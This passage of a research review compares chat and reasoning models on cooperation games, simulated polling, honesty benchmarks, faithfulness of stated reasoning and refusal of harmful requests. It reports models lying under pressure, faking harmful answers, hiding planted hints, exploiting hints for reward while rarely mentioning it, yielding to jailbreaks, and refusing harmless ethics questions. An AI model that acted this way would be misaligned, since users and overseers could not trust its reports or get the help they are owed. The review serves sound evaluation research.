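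The models' explanations fit their choices. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini's explanation was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct for a single round. But over 15 rounds, the o1-mini players averaged only 39.8 tokens a round, about what a group earns when nobody contributes, while the GPT-4o players averaged 48.1.

### Newer models respond to their partner

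Both sets of experiments used models that developers have since replaced several times. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three older chat models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Each player earned five points if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned seven and the cooperator two.

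The researchers varied the partner's reputation, facial expressions and strategy. Its reputation was good, bad or unknown. After each round, it showed a computer-generated face, which might express joy at mutual cooperation or regret at a missed chance to exploit the model. Its strategy was either generous or extortionate. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, while an extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating and exploited it the rest of the time.

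Averaged over all conditions, the reasoning models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, and the older models ranged from 43% (GPT-4o) to 57% (Claude 3.5). These averages show no sign of a general fall in cooperation.

The reasoning models' cooperation did depend heavily on how the partner behaved. They cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. The older models cooperated with generous partners 74.4% of the time. The paper gives their rate with extortionate partners as 33.4%, but this is probably an error, because it repeats the figure for partners with a bad reputation and doesn't fit the other averages, which imply between 20% and 28%.

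The response did not grow stronger in every developer's models. The researchers measured the share of variation in cooperation that the partner's strategy explained, after setting aside what other factors explained. Between generations, this share rose from 0.32 to 0.86 for Gemini but hardly changed for Claude (0.96 and 0.95) or GPT (0.72 and 0.69). It was 0.18 for people in an earlier experiment with the same design, so Gemini moved away from human behaviour, and Claude and GPT were already far from it. However, people vary more among themselves, which lowers their figure even if each person reacts strongly to a partner.

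#### The harmony game

To test whether the models understood the payoffs, de Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, in which cooperating serves the common good and earns a player more whatever the partner does. Both selfish and generous players should therefore always cooperate. The older models did so only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes called defection safer because its partner had a competitive reputation, although defecting always earned it fewer points. The reasoning models cooperated in 100% of rounds.

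The older models' cooperation in other games may therefore partly be a habit that depended little on the payoffs. But the researchers point out that the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training. When they reduced the newer models' thinking budgets, those models still did better in the harmony game than the older ones, so longer reasoning when answering doesn't explain all of the improvement. In the main experiments, the newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones didn't, and this requirement can itself change a model's choices.

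### Does reasoning make models selfish?

The dictator game is the best test of selfishness, because it requires no strategy and leaves little to misunderstand. A player who cares only about money keeps everything. o1 gave away 42% on average and kept everything in only 16% of trials, and even DeepSeek-R1 gave away 28%, so these models were not simply maximising their own payoff. The reasoning models still gave less than their chat counterparts in all four pairs, including the nine-point fall when Claude's thinking was on. A better understanding of the payoffs can't easily explain that, so reasoning seems to make models somewhat less generous, at least in 2025 models.

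The much larger falls in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game are easier to explain by a better understanding of the games. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the others do. A model that works this out and assumes it should score as many points as possible will defect. The same model would cooperate in the harmony game and with a generous partner over many rounds, as the newer models did. Training with rewards for correct answers might encourage this approach by teaching a model to treat a game as a problem with a best solution, but none of these studies tested that training by itself.

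Better understanding doesn't explain all of these results. Over ten rounds, the groups of o1 players earned less than a fifth as much as the groups of GPT-4o players, so their calculations didn't serve even their own interests. And people who fully understand the payoffs often cooperate anyway. In the last round against a generous partner, when cooperation could bring no future benefit, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. All three had mastered the harmony game, so they probably differ in what they treat as the aim of the game, which is closer to a difference in values than in understanding.

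The chat models are also a poor stand-in for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* gives a human range of 20% to 50% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o's cooperation rate was 95%, 45 points above that range, while o1's was 16%, four points below it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 46 points above the range, and its Thinking version was 17 points below. By this standard, the reasoning model in each pair was both less cooperative and more humanlike. The stakes and instructions differed between studies, so the exact distances mean little, but a cooperation rate above 90% is plainly unusual for people.

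The result is the opposite in the game with sanctions, because people contributed almost everything in it. So whether reasoning moves a model towards or away from people depends on how cooperative people are in that situation, and a study without human players can't show which happens.

### Can models answer a survey as particular people would?

In all these experiments, the models answered for themselves. Researchers have also asked models to answer as someone else, which tests how well a model can imitate people. A model could do this well and still express quite different values in its ordinary replies.

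The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built a "digital twin" for each of thousands of people who had taken its surveys. A model received the person's demographic details, 71 answers about their attitudes, and a short profile that GPT-5.1 had written in the role of a social scientist (*Methodology*, 2026). The model then answered the survey one question at a time and could see its earlier answers.

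Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares two models on a survey of 6,700 people. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates of the percentage choosing each answer were off by 11.4 points on average, and GPT-5.1's by 13.3. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so the gap between them doesn't show whether more reasoning would help. They also made different mistakes. In the real survey, 69% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70% of Claude's simulated respondents and 100% of GPT's. But 56% of real respondents thought that most big issues had clear solutions, compared with 57% of GPT's simulated respondents and 25% of Claude's.

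The twins agreed with each other much more than people do. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), for example, 98% of the synthetic respondents thought China benefited more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

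Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, looked for the source of this uniformity. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions about attitudes. The personal details in the prompt explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. The models' answers were closer than those of real individuals to what is typical for a given profile, but they correlated only weakly (0.28 and 0.26) with the answers of the real person behind the profile. Repeating a question didn't restore the missing variety, since the repeated answers varied only 12% as much as the answers of people with the same profile.

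This also matters for the Moral Machine result, because Takemoto measured distance from the average person. A model can come close to that average without reproducing the disagreement among people, and a study that reports only averages won't show that mismatch.

In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared model-generated answers with a survey of 1,500 American adults. Switching to GPT-5 with written reasoning, and adding voter turnout and an attitude question to each profile, did not reliably make the answers more accurate. The researchers changed the model, the reasoning and the profiles together, so a benefit from one could have masked harm from another. The polling firm Verasight published the report and has a commercial interest in whether models can replace human respondents.

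## Are reasoning models more honest or less?

Models usually recommend honesty more often when they reason before answering. Whether reasoning training makes them more honest is less clear, because few studies compare a reasoning model with a chat model trained from the same starting model. Larger models state more correct facts, but they don't lie less often when a prompt gives them a reason to.

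### How to tell a lie from a mistake

A model that gives a false answer may be lying, or it may not know the true answer. Many tests of truthfulness don't separate these cases, so a model can improve its score just by learning more facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates them by asking a model about the same fact with and without pressure to lie.

Each of their 1,500 scenarios concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about it neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, B. A separate prompt, written by a person, gives the model a motive to say something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. The model's reply contains its statement, S. Another language model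 works out what S and B assert about the proposition, and a program compares the two.

The model has lied if S differs from B, and it is inaccurate if B differs from the truth. A model that believes a wrong figure and repeats it under pressure is therefore honest but inaccurate. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of scenarios in which the model lies. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 86.4% of cases.

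"Belief" here means only an answer that the model gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to change it. Many of the prompts also give the model a task that calls for saying something false, so a high rate of lying may partly reflect how well the model follows instructions.

### More computing power, but not more honesty

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but also to lie more often. The rank correlation between training computing power and accuracy was 0.87, and between computing power and honesty it was −0.60.

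Part of the negative correlation comes from the scoring, which counts a model as not lying if it dodges the question or has no consistent belief. Very small models often have no consistent belief. The Qwen2.5 chat models are an example. In the table, "neither" covers evasion, refusal and missing beliefs, and the last column excludes those cases.

| Parameters | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honest, as a share of honest answers and lies |
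|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 51% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 49% |
| 3 billion | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 43% |
| 14 billion | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 36% |
| 32 billion | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 40% |
| 72 billion | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 32% |

The smallest model lied least mainly because it rarely took a position that contradicted or confirmed a belief. But the last column also falls, so the larger Qwen2.5 models were more likely to lie when they did take a position. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 shows no trend, with 44% at 8 billion parameters, 38% at 70 billion and 44% at 405 billion.

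Ren and colleagues made a similar correction by dropping the scenarios in which a model had no belief. The negative correlation weakened, and it disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. In a forum post about *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not confident that it gets worse.

They think high scores come from design decisions and fine-tuning rather than from pretraining alone. One of their experiments fits this view. Using the method from *Utility Engineering*, they fitted a ranking to each model's choices between outcomes, and added 20 outcomes about honesty, such as returning a lost wallet or hiding a product defect from a client. They then subtracted the average value of the dishonest outcomes from that of the honest ones. Models with a larger difference tended to lie less (a correlation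 of about −0.52 with all scenarios included). A model's stated preference for honesty therefore predicts its behaviour under pressure to some extent, but far from completely.

### Chat and reasoning models on the same test

The published scores allow two rough comparisons between a chat model and a reasoning model from the same developer.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
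| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.7% | 42.9% | 32.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 63.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 20.3% | 25.2% | 54.5% | 49.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 lied about 11 points less often than DeepSeek-V3. With 1,500 scenarios, the margin of error on that difference is under four points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. QwQ lied much less than its chat counterpart, but it also told the truth less often. More than half of its results were neither honest nor lies, and its accuracy fell, so it probably often failed to give clear or consistent answers.

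These pairs don't support the idea that reasoning training makes models lie more. They also don't show that rewards for correct answers make models honest, because DeepSeek-R1's training mixed those rewards with other methods.

More recent honesty scores vary widely between reasoning models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a score of about 45% for CWM, a model for computer code, and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Both models write out their reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain the roughly 43-point gap.

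The result also depends on whether the judge reads the reasoning, as in the safety tests by Latif and colleagues. In the same report, honesty scores were lower when only the final answer counted, because the reasoning often showed knowledge or uncertainty that was missing from the answer. The lower score is the relevant one for users who see only the answer.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also scored high in *Lies We Can See* (2026), which ran the public part of the test on 12 models that handle both images and text. The paper had the same models play a game in which an imposter has to deceive the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini won about as often as the average model when playing the imposter. None of the statistical tests found a reliable link between honesty scores and success at deception, but 12 models are too few to rule one out.

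### What happens when honesty costs money?

Yuan and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning more directly, by having the same models answer with and without it. They wrote a set of dilemmas called DoubleBind, in which they could vary how much money honesty costs. In the dilemma about the manager who praises the wrong person, admitting the truth means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. They also added costs to an existing set, DailyDilemmas, which includes a case where a video game player can report a bug or exploit it to win a match with prize money.

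The researchers labelled one option as honest and the other as deceptive, but the model saw them only as "A" and "B". In the immediate condition, they measured the probability of each letter straight after the dilemma. In the reasoning condition, they first told the model to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length. The main experiments used the chat models Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Olmo 3 (7 billion).

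When the models answered immediately, they gave the honest option the higher probability about 80% of the time, and that probability tended to fall as honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made models of all sizes in all three families significantly more likely to choose honesty. They generally became more honest as they reasoned longer.

The order of the options doesn't explain this increase in honesty. The models tended to choose whichever option came last, and reasoning reduced that bias, so honesty rose most when the deceptive option was last. But honesty also rose in nearly every condition when the honest option was last.

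The instruction to reason may affect honesty as much as the reasoning itself. When the model's final answer differed from its immediate one, the researchers checked which option it favoured at the end of each sentence. Often it had already switched to honesty before writing any reasoning, so some of the effect must come from the instruction.

#### Models trained to reason

The finding that longer reasoning brings more honesty rests mainly on models without reasoning training. Gemini 3 Flash, which Google DeepMind trained to think before answering, also became more honest when it reasoned, but setting its reasoning to low, medium or high made a negligible difference. Yuan and colleagues also tested the reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, but they present those results only as charts in an appendix and don't analyse whether these versions are more honest than the chat models.

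These findings concern only the advice models give. A model that recommends giving a colleague credit might still deceive someone when carrying out a task itself, and the researchers list this as a limitation.

### Are deceptive answers less stable?

Reasoning might make models more honest by producing good arguments for honesty. Yuan and colleagues also propose an explanation that doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. In their account, an honest answer corresponds to a larger region of the model's possible internal states than a deceptive one does. Writing any long text moves the model among these states, and it is more likely to end up in the larger region.

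Their evidence is that deceptive answers are easier to overturn than honest ones. The researchers reworded the dilemmas, sampled new chains of reasoning, and added small random numbers to the model's internal activity while it reasoned. Each change turned deceptive answers into honest ones more often than the reverse. Adding the random numbers when the model answered immediately mostly had no significant effect.

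However, this kind of asymmetry can arise without any special geometry. If a model picked the honest option at random 80% of the time, then on a second attempt 80% of its deceptive answers would become honest, while only 20% of its honest answers would become deceptive. Real answers are less random than this, but the rarer answer will still tend to look less stable.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took a model's internal states just before two honest or two deceptive answers and blended one into the other step by step. In Gemma 3 12B, the probability of the deceptive answer dropped below one half somewhere along 31 of 192 paths between deceptive answers, while the probability of the honest answer never dropped that low between honest ones. In Olmo 3, these drops occurred on about half of the deceptive paths and none of the honest ones. The two smallest models, Gemma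 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, showed no drops on either kind of path unless the researchers added noise. The proposed geometry may therefore exist in some models and hardly at all in others, even though reasoning made all of them more honest.

The dilemmas in which reasoning switched a model from deception to honesty also differed between models. For an average pair of models, both switched in only 17% of the dilemmas where at least one did. If good arguments for honesty were the main cause, models should have switched in the same dilemmas more often.

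#### Can a reader predict the decision from the reasoning?

If the arguments in a model's reasoning determined its decision, a reader should be able to predict the decision from the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to do this with reasoning by Gemma 3 27B, cut off just before it revealed the choice. Half of the texts led to honest recommendations and half to deceptive ones. Gemini predicted the honest ones with about 97% accuracy and the deceptive ones with about 53%.

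The reasoning is better evidence than the researchers suggest when they describe the second figure as no better than chance. Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive cases and only 3% of the honest ones, so its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. But nearly half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that seemed to lead to an honest one.

In one example, a babysitter has fed chicken to the child of strict vegetarians and must say who ate it. The babysitter could claim to have eaten it, which Gemma's reasoning described as a direct lie that would erode personal integrity. Gemma then recommended that lie to protect the child and save the babysitter's job.

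The gap was smaller in a second version of the test, which used the first 1,000 words of each text. Accuracy on deceptive recommendations was 70% for Gemma, 81% for Qwen3 30B and 73% for Olmo 3, compared with 93% to 99% on honest ones. Some of these excerpts already revealed the decision, which makes this version easier.

### Deliberation has the opposite effect on people

Yuan and colleagues cite economic experiments on deception in which Valerio Capraro and colleagues found that people were more honest under time pressure. The usual interpretation is that people in a hurry rely on intuition, which favours the truth, and that with time to think they are more swayed by self-interest. Yuan and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study that links dishonest decisions to greater activity in the prefrontal cortex, which suggests that lying takes effort.

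The models' gain in honesty therefore makes them less humanlike in how they respond to deliberation. It is unknown whether their overall level of honesty also moved away from people's, because nobody gave people the same dilemmas. The people in the experiments were also making their own decisions, while the models were giving advice, and a person might well advise a friend to be more honest than they would be themselves. The imitation hypothesis could still be true, because written advice about lying may favour honesty more than people's conduct does.

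### Pretending to help with a harmful request

Honesty can also conflict with safety, because deceiving a user who makes a dangerous request may protect other people. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer such requests with instructions that look harmful but don't work. QwQ-32B, for example, described how to make chemicals that don't exist.

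To measure how often models prefer to fake an answer, the researchers gave them an explicit choice between faking, refusing and complying. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off. The figures are the percentages of requests for which a model chose to fake.

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 billion | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 14 billion | 3.9 | 2.2 |
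| 32 billion | 5.1 | 19.4 |
| **Average** | **3.6** | **5.5** |

The appendix text reverses the averages, giving 3.6% for thinking on, but the individual scores support the order shown here. The difference is not significant either way (p = 0.49).

This null result is weak evidence. The researchers compared four scores with four others, using a test based only on rank order. Even if every score with thinking on had been higher than every score with it off, p would have been 0.03, and a single exception would have raised it to 0.06. The average also combines opposite changes, since thinking reduced faking in the three smaller models and nearly quadrupled it in the largest. That could be an interaction between size and reasoning, but it depends on one model.

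The two settings also differed less than they sound. The prompt told every model to weigh the options in a scratchpad before choosing, so the models reasoned to some extent even with thinking off.

The researchers also compared checkpoints from after SFT and after DPO in two model families. The average faking rate was 3.0% after SFT and 2.6% after DPO, again not a significant difference. A model's faking rate also didn't predict how often it lied on MASK, although only nine models had taken both tests. Honesty may not be a single trait that a training stage raises or lowers.

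### Do models describe their own reasoning truthfully?

A model can also be honest or dishonest about itself. After GPT-4o replied to the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues asked it whether it had lied, using wording meant to release it from its assigned role. Its answers matched the test's classification in 83.6% of cases, so it could often report a lie accurately once the pressure was gone.

Models seem to have more trouble explaining what caused their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints planted in the prompts, such as a user's opinion or information the model should not have had. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

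Young found that training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. But the 12 models come from nine families, so the effect of a family is hard to distinguish from the peculiarities of one model. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods gave results up to 12.9 points apart on the same cases.

A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A less suspicious explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Under either explanation, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't see the acknowledgement.

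Larger models explain themselves somewhat better in some model families. Mayne and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 and found that the larger the model, the more its explanations helped predict its other choices. The share of explanations that misled every predictor was 15.1% for the smallest model and 7.4% for the largest. Commercial models showed no clear trend with size, and GPT-5.2 (7.7%) did only slightly better than the much smaller GPT-5 nano (8.4%). More reasoning brought only limited gains.

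Some evidence on reasoning training is available, mostly from earlier studies that Young summarises. One study compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and found the reasoning models substantially more likely to mention that a hint had influenced their answers, though it tested only hints that appeal to a user's opinion. Another found that outcome-based reinforcement learning made models modestly more likely to mention hints at first, but then stopped helping. When that training taught a model to exploit hints to earn reward, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

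## Do reasoning models comply with harmful requests more often?

Reasoning models trained to imitate another model's reasoning usually refuse far fewer harmful requests than the chat models they started from. Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RLVR) seems to weaken refusal much less, but in the clearest comparison it also improved the model's maths only a little.

### Three kinds of compliance

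Researchers measure three behaviours that are easy to confuse:

- obeying legitimate instructions, such as a request to end the reply with a certain phrase
- refusing harmful requests, such as one for undetectable malware
- answering harmless requests instead of refusing them by mistake

Testing only safety or only helpfulness can mislead, because a model could get full marks for safety by refusing every request, or for helpfulness by obeying every one.

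Testing all three also helps explain why a model refuses less. If reasoning training made the model more obedient, it would follow legitimate instructions better and refuse fewer requests, harmful or harmless. If the training damaged what the model learned as a chat model, it would follow instructions worse and might also refuse more harmless requests.

### A headline that mixes training methods

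Kini and colleagues compared chat and reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their summary chart shows the reasoning models doing worse on all six aspects of trustworthiness tested. Safety, for example, is 80% for the chat models and 20% for the reasoning models.

The safety score comes from distilled models, the stereotyping score from GRPO models, and the other four scores from SFT models. Where the researchers tested more than one training method, the chart shows the one that did worst. They tested refusal of harmful requests only in distilled models, so the fall from 80% to 20% is no evidence about reinforcement learning.

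Their toxicity test covers all three methods. The models had to continue the beginning of an offensive text, and a program scored the toxicity of the result from 0 to 100. With neutral instructions, the average was 17.7 for the five chat models, 20.3 for distilled models, 31.4 for GRPO models and 41.9 for SFT models. The order of the three methods changes when each reasoning model is compared with its own chat counterpart, because each group of reasoning models has a different set of counterparts.

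| Training method | Chat counterparts | Reasoning models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.7 | 31.4 | +21.7 |
| SFT | 24.0 | 41.9 | +18.0 |
| Distillation | 20.0 | 20.3 | +0.3 |

The small gap between GRPO and SFT means little because each group has only three or four models. The average for distillation combines increases and decreases, since toxicity rose by more than 11 points in a small Qwen model and a Llama model but fell by 17 and 5 points in two larger Qwen models.

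### What did reinforcement learning itself add?

The GRPO group doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. Two of its three models in the toxicity test are versions of Qwen3-4B, which Kini and colleagues compare with a separately released Qwen3 chat model. The third is DeepScaleR. They also tested the distilled R1 model it started from, so comparing those two shows what reinforcement learning added. All figures except the toxicity scores are percentages.

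| Measure | Qwen2.5-1.5B chat model | Distilled R1 model | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, told to avoid it | 10.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 16.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.0 | 49.8 | 46.4 |
| Personal details leaked after examples of leaking | 96.3 | 40.0 | 50.5 |
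| Personal details leaked after examples of refusing | 42.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

On every measure, the distilled model differs from the chat model far more than DeepScaleR differs from the distilled model. This comparison covers only one pair of very small models, but it tests the effect of reinforcement learning more directly than the group averages do.

DeepScaleR accounts for nearly all the bias that the GRPO models showed with neutral instructions. It gave stereotyped answers 43.0% of the time, while the other two models scored 0.2% and 0.0%, and the distilled model had already reached 39.0%. The GRPO average of 14.4%, compared with 4.9% for chat models, is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that rewards can amplify bias. The evidence is slightly better in the test where instructions told the models to ignore content policies without naming a group to attack. There, the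 other two GRPO models rose from 0% to 5.0% and 5.6%.

### Are these models refusing harmless questions?

In the ethics test, a model has to label everyday actions as "wrong" or "not wrong". One example is telling a scared little brother that the dentist is going to hurt. The SFT models refused most of these questions, though there is no good reason to refuse.

Some of these refusals may be failures to answer in the required form. The smallest SFT model refused every question, but it refused none after seeing five worked examples. The two larger SFT models refused even more often with examples than without, so this doesn't explain all the refusals.

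The SFT models' low accuracy (25.7%, compared with 59.1% for chat models) is also hard to interpret. It covers only the questions that a model answered, so the smallest SFT model has no score, and the average comes from the other two, which answered about a quarter of the questions. Random guessing would probably have scored higher, so the questions they answered may be unrepresentative, or the models may have favoured one of the two labels. Such low accuracy is not specific to reasoning training, since Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model that refused only 1.1% of the questions, scored 26.4%.

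The average refusal rate for GRPO models was 15.8%, again almost entirely because of DeepScaleR. The two Qwen3 models refused less than 1% of the time. Their accuracy was 37.0% and 51.0%, well below the Qwen3 chat model's 82.2%. But with five worked examples, they scored 87.7% and 96.3%, while the chat model scored only 57.5%. A lasting change in moral judgement wouldn't reverse like this, so the format of the question probably matters more.

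The privacy test has a different problem. Its prompts contain personal details of five people, such as email addresses, and then ask for one of those details. Repeating an address that the user has just supplied could count as following a legitimate instruction. In the clearest version, which first shows the model three examples of refusing, chat models still revealed the details 22.4% of the time, distilled models 5.1% and SFT models 82.7%, so the SFT models largely failed to follow the examples. The GRPO models show no common pattern. Compared with their chat counterparts, DeepScaleR leaked much less, one Qwen3 model leaked much more (34.6% instead of 0%), and the other leaked about as often.

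### Does distance from the chat model explain the changes?

Kini and colleagues suspect that all these changes come from a general shift in the models' output probabilities. On the ethics questions, the KL divergence from the 1.5-billion-parameter chat model was 19 for DeepScaleR, 27 for the distilled model and 410 for the SFT model. Refusal rates followed the same order, at 46%, 50% and 100%.

The link breaks down across tests. DeepScaleR's divergence was 18 times higher on the toxicity prompts than on the ethics questions, although its toxicity rose by only 12 points and its refusals by 46. Part of the reason may be the length of the outputs, because the total divergence has two parts:

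KL(reasoning and answer) = KL(reasoning) + average KL(answer, given the reasoning)

Small differences at each token of a long chain of reasoning add up to a large first term, so the total can be large even if the model's answers hardly change. The researchers describe the analysis as diagnostic rather than causal.

### Distilled models refuse less and obey less

In a more direct comparison, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested four distilled reasoning models against the chat models that developers had trained them from, in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*. (They count s1.1 as distilled, while Kini and colleagues class the s1.1 series as SFT. Both terms describe training on another model's written reasoning.) The figures are percentages, and the instructions are checkable, such as a required closing phrase.

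| Model | Instructions followed | Harmful requests refused | Refused with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.8 | 95.2 | – |
| OpenThinker-7B | 34.2 | 37.3 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 77.3 | 95.0 | – |
| OpenThinker-32B | 54.2 | 46.0 | 88.5 |
| s1.1-32B | 37.3 | 49.4 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 89.8 | 95.6 | – |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76.9 | 89.2 | 99.2 |

All four reasoning models followed fewer legitimate instructions and refused fewer harmful requests. This pattern is more consistent with damage to their chat training than with greater obedience. The failures to follow instructions were often small. In one case, R1-Distill-Llama-70B understood the task but added "the" to a sentence the user had specified exactly.

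The fall ranges from 6 points in the Llama model to 58 in OpenThinker-7B. The models differ in both size and training examples, so the table can't show which difference explains the Llama model's smaller fall.

The researchers also tested jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The chat models refused only 11% to 20% of these, so their refusal rates had little room to fall. The two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models refused about 5%, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused 28%, more than its chat counterpart.

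#### How much of the loss comes from reasoning while answering?

Turning thinking off restored many of the refusals. In OpenThinker-32B, it recovered 42 of the 49 points lost. The weights still contained most of the tendency to refuse, but writing out the reasoning often suppressed it. Latif and colleagues found much smaller effects of thinking in Qwen3.

However, turning thinking off lowered OpenThinker-7B's score on a general knowledge test from 39% to 16%. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test whether models refused harmless requests, so some of the recovered refusals may come from a general tendency to refuse too much.

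They also judged the safety of the reasoning and the answer separately. On jailbreaks, R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave an unsafe answer 79% of the time after unsafe reasoning and 43% of the time after safe reasoning. They call unsafe reasoning the primary cause of unsafe answers, but a well-disguised request could also cause both the unsafe reasoning and the unsafe answer. *When Thinking Backfires*, an ICLR 2026 paper, likewise links weaker refusal to particular patterns of reasoning.

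### Can rewards for correct answers leave safety intact?

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for RLVR in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They prove that RLVR leaves safety unchanged under certain conditions, and then test several models.

#### The theorem

The proof assumes that every answer follows one of a limited number of "token paths". A path determines the chance g that the answer is correct and the chance s that it is safe. If training reaches the best possible result for a reward with a KL penalty, the average safety of the answers changes by

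Δ = Cov(s, w) / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the covariance and average are over the starting model's answers. If correctness and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. The formula also applies to other traits, such as ignoring a student's wish to avoid calculus.

The theorem is correct, but it treats each prompt separately, as the basic formula for RLVR does. It therefore doesn't address the main worry, which is that training on maths or code also changes the model's answers to other requests. No answer to a request for malware is rewarded, so the theorem predicts no change in how the model answers such requests. Independence also fails if harmful answers receive higher rewards.

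For cases where independence fails, Cho and colleagues prove an upper limit on the change in safety:

|Δ| ≤ √χ²(π* ‖ π<sub>0</sub>)

where χ² is another measure of the distance between the trained model π* and the starting model π<sub>0</sub>. This limit is loose. Their penalties were very weak (β = 0.0001 for the smaller models), so the best possible model would give almost only correct answers. If the starting model was right 90% of the time and each path either always or never succeeded, safety could still change by up to 33 points. If it was right half the time or less, the limit would rule out nothing.

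#### The experiments

The experiments are more informative. Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models with their starting models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Five had trained on maths and one on code. The researchers gave each model 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, covering subjects such as hate speech and physical safety, and a classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR, but rose by 24.8 points in two models trained by SFT.

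The fall in the rate of harmful answers after RLVR comes entirely from two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model gave harmful answers to about 60% of the prompts before any reinforcement learning, so it had few guardrails to lose. In the other four pairs, the rate rose by an average of 2.4 points, a small increase that the pooled result hides.

Three of the reasoning models started from the same chat model, so they give the fairest comparison between methods. The rate of harmful answers is a percentage of all 1,418 prompts, calculated from the results for each collection. The last two columns show the percentage of problems solved in two maths tests.

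| Model | Harmful answers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8 | 81.6 | 13.3 |
| After RLVR | 13.8 | 82.2 | 16.7 |
| After SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 25.0 | 93.2 | 60.0 |
| After SFT (s1.1-32B) | 44.1 | 91.6 | 53.3 |

RLVR did much less harm than SFT, but it also hardly improved the model's maths. A modest amount of RLVR can therefore leave most refusals in place, but the comparison doesn't test what would happen if training continued until the model solved as many problems as OpenThinker. Harmful answers increased mainly in the largest and most varied collection, where the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. With 1,000 prompts, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

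Of the two SFT models, OpenThinker-32B solved more maths problems than s1.1-32B and gave far fewer harmful answers, so better maths doesn't come with a fixed loss of safety. The choice of training examples probably matters, though the developers also used different numbers of them.

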